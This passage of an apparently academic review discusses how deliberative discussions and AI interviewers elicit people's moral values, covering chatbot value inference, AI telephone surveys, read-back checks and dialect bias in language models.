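Chen counted testimony and storytelling as justification, as Sanders and Young would want, and the published excerpts contain several examples. One participant, arguing for water tanks in schools, had noticed that children who leave at break to find a drink usually do not come back. Another, discussing household toilets, said, "Sometimes we don't have water to drink". Both were describing what they had seen while making an argument, so testimony and argument differ less sharply than the dispute suggests.

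Testimony can also mislead. One opponent of the waste-water ban had seen several farmers use toilet water, and said that people always ate such vegetables and "nothing happens". Others in the discussions blamed the practice for cholera. The speaker's experience was worth hearing, especially on the price of vegetables, but it was poor evidence about the cause of cholera. A medical expert could help the group with that question without dismissing the speaker's other points.

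In Uganda, district officials had been replacing small schools and clinics with larger ones that were further apart. Participants wanted closer ones, even if they were more basic. They explained that young children could not walk so far, and that parents kept daughters at home for fear of assault on the way.

Greeting was part of the discussions in Tamale too. Moderators followed local custom and called participants "brother" and "sister" instead of using their names, and one participant introduced a point with "Just like my father is saying". Chen's coding gave little weight to this, counting a reply such as "Yes my brother you are right" as simple and a reply with a reason as substantive. Young might answer that the simple reply is valuable because it shows a nervous speaker that someone has listened.

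Replies of either kind were rare. Of the 38 in the hand-coded set, 37 were substantive, but they made up only 9% of all contributions. People mostly gave their own opinions instead of answering each other's. The discussions look more like a series of statements than a debate, which may suit people who find it hard to argue on the spot.

The percentages also combine everyone who spoke, so readers cannot tell whether people who had never been to school gave as many reasons as graduates, or spoke much at all. Researchers could check this by matching each contribution to the speaker's schooling. They could also interview quiet participants afterwards about what they would have liked to say, with one-to-one support for those who want it.

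Someone like Marta might do well in such a group, because she could tell the story of the hospital without having to state a principle. But if a fluent neighbour explained what the story meant, she might accept his explanation out of politeness. An interviewer who had written down her story before the group met could go back over it with her afterwards and ask whether the neighbour had got it right.

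## AI systems that interview people about their values

A careful interviewer would go back over Marta's story with her, but large surveys rarely have time for that. A language model could interview thousands of people cheaply and in many languages, and it could wait as long as someone needed to find a word. It might also work out what people value from ordinary conversation, without a questionnaire. Researchers have begun to test both ideas, but mostly on students and other fluent people. They have also asked about general values or the facts of people's lives more often than about moral judgements.

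### A month of chatting with Day

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for several weeks with a chatbot called Day. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, with instructions to talk like a good friend and bring up new topics. The instructions did not mention values. Participants typed an average of about 159 messages each, on topics like work, rodeos and Thai food.

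They also completed a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It has 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to care for nature, and respondents rate how much each person resembles them from 1 to 6. The descriptions cover 19 values, including moral ones, such as justice and tolerance, and non-moral ones, such as pleasure and excitement.

Software then split each conversation into overlapping batches of four messages, and a language model picked the two most relevant topics in each batch. From the same conversations, the model wrote answers to five questions in the person's voice. It also filled in the questionnaire as it predicted the person would, with a reason for every answer.

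Participants checked all of this in a long video interview. They could click on a topic to see the messages it came from. They also rated four answers to each of the five questions from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), without knowing how the model had produced the answers. Participants had written three of the questions themselves, such as how to make up with someone you have wronged. The table gives the average ratings.

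| What the model had to go on | Duties of the wealthy | Community or individual freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The first two questions are the closest to moral ones, and for those the questionnaire scores were about as useful as a month of conversation. People who read easily could therefore fill in the questionnaire instead. Marta might prefer the conversation, since she could mention the hospital without having to state a principle, but she would have had to type a month of messages.

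The model's questionnaire answers exactly matched the participants' own 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. Random answers would do so about 17% and 44% of the time. Agreement varied a lot between values. In the last column of the next table, 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means agreement no better than chance. Large misses lower the score more than small ones.

| Value | Within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
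|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Thinking for oneself | 75% | 0.01 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 49% | 0.11 |
| A secure and stable society | 54% | 0.08 |

The row for thinking for oneself looks contradictory. Almost everyone probably rated this value highly, as did the model, so its ratings were close to each person's but didn't distinguish between people.

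### What the model got wrong

One participant, a doctoral student, rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model's answer on his behalf was 2, with the explanation that the subject had never come up. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues treat his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. He may have learned something about himself, but the model's only evidence was that he hadn't mentioned the subject. This kind of mistake will do the most harm to people who say little, because the system will rate too many things as unimportant to them.

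The model also drew too much from stray remarks. It inferred that one man did not care about wealth partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab. After a woman told Day that she existed as if embarrassed to exist, the model gave her a 6 for how important it was to her that nobody should shame her. She had given herself a 3 and explained that she didn't much care what other people thought.

Across the group, the model tended to overstate how much people valued autonomy and understate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that this slant came from its training data. Their participants had an average age of 23, and many were changing countries or careers, so the sample probably included few people with traditional values. The model's errors could be larger for an older villager who puts tradition first, but we can't tell from this study.

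Participants who spoke several languages sometimes thought the model had their views right but didn't sound like them. An Italian speaker, for example, objected to slang she would never use. It is harder to notice when the model gets the voice right but the views wrong. The model gave a Danish man 5 for wanting power over others, when he had given himself 2, and explained the score in a style much like his own. He rejected the score, but someone less alert might accept a wrong opinion because it sounds like them. The ratings of the five answers have the same weakness, since "like me" covers both what a person thinks and how she talks.

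The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard. In a blind comparison, five of the 20 participants thought a chart of the model's answers represented them better than a chart of their own. One had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that next time she might answer more as the model had. Participants gave these explanations after reading the model's reasons, so it is hard to tell whether they were correcting their original answers or had been persuaded by the model. Repeating the questionnaire a few weeks later, without showing the model's reasons, would help distinguish the two.

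Inferring values from casual talk also takes away people's chance to decline to answer, because nobody has asked them a question. Even a bad form lets them leave a question blank. Although the participants had agreed to the study, 17 of them still worried about companies using this technology to build profiles of people's values.

### Interviewers that speak

People who can't read or type need a spoken interview. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared six ways of putting ten questions to 315 married women in rural northern India. 38% of the women had never been to school, and another 44% had only primary education. The questions were about the women's lives rather than their moral views. They began with age and schooling and moved on to whether the women could go out alone, what they used during their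 periods, and who decided whether they would have another child.

| Format | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| A local volunteer reads a paper form aloud | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 51% |
| Automated voice on a web page | 68% |
| Automated voice by telephone | 74% |
| AI telephone interviewer with a respectful, patient manner | 83% |
| The same, with local dialect and sounds such as "hmm" | 89% |

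The patient AI interviewer spoke slowly, reassured women who hesitated and reminded them that they could skip any question. They nevertheless answered more questions than women in the first four groups. (The last two rows did not differ significantly, so the dialect and the "hmm" may have added nothing.)

This is encouraging, but the comparison between people and AI was not fair. The volunteers had to follow a fixed script, while the AI could tell a nervous woman to take her time. A volunteer with the same freedom might have done as well. Maurya also assigned formats to volunteers according to what was practical, with only three or four volunteers for each, so differences between districts or volunteers could explain part of the gap. Nobody checked whether the extra answers were true, and a woman who wanted to please the friendly voice could have finished the interview by simply agreeing.

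The women did not know that the voice belonged to an AI. Maurya did not tell them because explaining it properly might have confused people with little experience of AI, and acknowledges that this weakens their consent. It also makes the result hard to interpret, since some women may have spoken freely because they thought they were talking to a sympathetic woman from the area.

*AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) reports an American test in which the system told people it was an AI. It called members of a survey panel who had agreed to telephone surveys. Of the 70 who picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction and 30 finished. The announcement may not have been the reason people hung up, because people hang up on human interviewers too and the test had no human comparison group. A human interviewer later called 24 of the respondents. Most said they had been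 at least as comfortable with the AI as they would have been with a person, including six who said they had been more comfortable. Several of the researchers worked for the company that built the system.

Studies that do compare AI with human interviewers, or ask people which they prefer, have used fluent volunteers:

- Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with a person or an AI. The AI asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time and drew out about 65% more text. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions, perhaps because it is easier to refuse a machine. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the same experiment, adds that answers to human interviewers were slightly more specific, though not significantly so.
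- In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 47% of 66 respondents said they had felt less pressure than with a human researcher. Yet 38% leaned towards a human interviewer when asked to compare the two, against 20% who leaned towards the AI. Some complained about an unnatural voice and faulty speech recognition.

People may be franker when they feel less pressure, but a friendly chatbot can make them feel it again. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites research in which people disclosed more about themselves to a more conversational chatbot, but also presented themselves slightly more favourably.

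Speech recognition is a more basic obstacle for many of the people who most need a spoken format. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems, which got about 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. Systems have improved much since then. Leybzon and colleagues report that their system sometimes understood muffled or accented speech that human reviewers found difficult, but they give no error rates by accent. Neither they nor Maurya report results for people with speech impairments. Until someone does, it would be rash to assume that an AI interviewer can understand people whose own families needed years to learn to understand them.

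Pauses are another problem. In the first round of American calls, the respondent and the system sometimes waited for each other to speak. The engineers fixed this by having the system prompt people whenever it detected idleness. That works for a survey about household finances, but not for people who need a long silence before they answer. Respondents should be able to set how long the system waits.

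### When a rough answer becomes a fluent one

In the same calls, the system asked people about their politics and offered answers such as "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal". When someone said only "liberal", it recorded "somewhat liberal" without checking, and the respondent had no way of knowing. For the second round, the engineers made the system ask which answer the person meant.

When an AI interviewer summarizes a person's moral view, it can turn a remark about one event into a general principle. Suppose Marta says, "She just sat there. You don't do that to someone," and the system writes, "Marta believes that promises are binding because other people rely on them." Marta was talking about one friend on one afternoon. She has never said that promises bind in general, and she once broke a promise of secrecy because a friend was in danger. The summary is a reasonable guess, and a philosopher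 would probably rate it above her own words, but anyone who later compares it with her conduct will find a contradiction that the system introduced.

An honest summary can be just as fluent and stay closer to what Marta said: "Marta thinks it was wrong to leave her friend waiting." It leaves out her reason because she hasn't given it yet, and the interviewer can then ask what made the waiting bad.

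Listeners often penalize bad phrasing, so there is a case for letting an AI system rewrite people's answers. A good rewriter could have turned Stanley Gruca's file into a respectable case against war, but, like a good adviser, it could have done the same for a man with no objection to war. If a system rewrites an answer for any purpose, the original words and the recording should stay beside the new version, as they should when a human helper suggests changes.

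### Reading the answer back

The obvious safeguard is a read-back check, in which the interviewer reads the summary aloud and the person corrects it. She doesn't need to be able to read, and she decides whether the summary is accurate, since only she knows what she meant.

Asking people to approve a summary of their views works worst as a check for those who tend to agree. Suppose a system interviews 100 people and gets 20 summaries wrong. Sixty of the people correct any mistake they hear, and the other 40 approve everything. If the mistakes are spread evenly, 88 people approve the first version they hear, and eight of the approved summaries are wrong. But people who speak haltingly may be both harder to summarise and more used to going along with others. If 16 of the 20 mistakes concern the 40 who always agree, only four mistakes are corrected, so the approval rate rises to 96%, with 16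 of the approved summaries wrong.

A fluent explanation adds to the pressure to agree. The doctoral student who changed his mind about national security had strong encouragement to disagree, because he was educated and the study was about whether AI understands people. Someone who has spent her life being corrected by professionals has much less encouragement to do so.

People can also approve a summary that is too vague. In the experiment with Day, participants rated answers based on random values around the middle of the scale, and some described them as nice or general enough to fit anyone. For example, "Marta cares about treating people well" would pass almost any read-back, although it doesn't mention promises.

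Some changes would make the check harder to pass by accident:

1. The system plays back the person's own words before it offers a summary, so that she has something to compare it with.
2. It reads two summaries in random order, one of them containing a mistake, and asks which is closer.
3. It gets a plain fact wrong on purpose, such as saying that the friend waited ten minutes. If Marta objects that it was two hours, her later approval means more. The interviewer should explain the trick afterwards.
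4. It tries out the summary on a new case, such as a promise to keep a dangerous secret.

Yun and colleagues did something like the second of these when they mixed in answers opposite to the person's views. Participants mostly rejected these opposing answers, although less firmly on community and freedom (3.10) than on their own questions (2.27). People can agree with both sides of a broad question, so a read-back should use particular cases where it can. Nobody seems to have tested these safeguards with people who read little or who tend to acquiesce.

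### Prejudice against dialect and non-native writing

After the interview, researchers may have a model sort or score the answers, and the model may be biased against some people's style, as a human listener might be. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, ran seven programs meant to detect machine-written text on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the programs labelled about 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Plain wording contributed to the errors, since the figure fell to about 12% when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays.

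*AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) describes experiments in which language models judged the writers of short texts in African American English or standard American English. In an imaginary murder case, the models chose the death penalty for about 28% of the African American English speakers and 23% of the standard American English speakers. The newer models in the study gave favourable descriptions of Black people when asked directly, so a researcher who only asked for their opinions would have missed the prejudice.

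Both studies tested systems that are now out of date, but the problem persisted in 2025, when Bui and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* that every model they tested linked dialect speakers with unflattering traits. The models in use in late 2026 may be better or worse, but this is easy to test. A researcher can give the scoring model the same answers twice, once as people gave them and once with the grammar corrected. If the model scores "because its right" lower than "because it is right", it is penalizing people for their grammar.

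Even without prejudice, it is hard to identify values in a short text. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) compared how people and a language model classified the values in survey answers. Agreement beyond chance was 0.49 between two human readers and 0.55 between a human and the model. The first reader had seen the model's results before finishing her own, which may have raised the model's score. The people who wrote the answers took no part in classifying them, so two readers could agree and both be wrong.

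### Who gets to say what AI should value

Those answers came from a survey of 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries, an unusually wide range for research on AI and values. But all of them spoke English, and they had to write two to five sentences of their own describing how an AI system should behave. Marta would have given up on the question, which is more than 100 words long and includes phrases such as "characteristics, personality traits or features you believe the AI should consistently exhibit".

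The open format did reveal differences that a tick box would have hidden. Nearly half the respondents asked for truthfulness, but some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views included. A spoken interview with follow-up questions could bring out such differences without requiring anyone to write. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to let the public help write the principles that an AI company trains its models on, and it included only US citizens.

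In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue that people often can't put their values into words and that text-based chat makes this harder. They had participants keep a diary of exchanges with AI that had gone wrong, then work with pictures, metaphors and controls such as sliders. The approach might well suit people who struggle with written questions, but the 12 participants were recruited through academic networks and used AI for research.

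A questionnaire from October 2026 is closer to ordinary practice. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, wanted a standard way to measure whether people feel that an AI system shares their values. They recruited 673 English speakers in the United States and Britain through an online panel and had them rate 106 statements about an AI system they had watched or read about. Of these, 601 passed the checks and finished. The researchers then removed another 88 responses as careless, because people had failed attention checks, answered very fast or given the same answer too many times in a row. They analysed 518, or 77% of the original recruits. (The paper's totals differ by a few people from one page to another.)

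These losses are not unusual. But Hegemann and colleagues do not report the education, disabilities or first language of the people who dropped out, so readers cannot tell whether the rules mainly excluded careless people or poor readers. Everyone in the study had joined an online panel that pays people to read and answer questions in English, which would have kept out many poor readers before the first check.

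The finished scale could mislead researchers about people who tend to agree with any statement. All eight statements about whether the system understands the user are positive, such as that it "can put itself in my shoes". All five about whether it acts on the user's values are negative, such as "I reject [this system/agent]'s preferred action". Someone who ticks "agree" every time scores 4 out of 5 for understanding and 2 out of 5 for action, once the researcher reverses the negative items. They appear to think that the system understands them well but ignores their wishes, when they may have no such opinion. Mixing positive and negative statements within each part would fix this.

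Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers might one day use the scale to train AI systems. In one version, a second model would read a conversation and fill in the scale for the user. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether its answers would match the user's, and propose collecting both to find out. The model's answers would be a proxy report based only on a transcript. The comparison should include people who say little, because the model that read Day's conversations treated silence on a subject as indifference.
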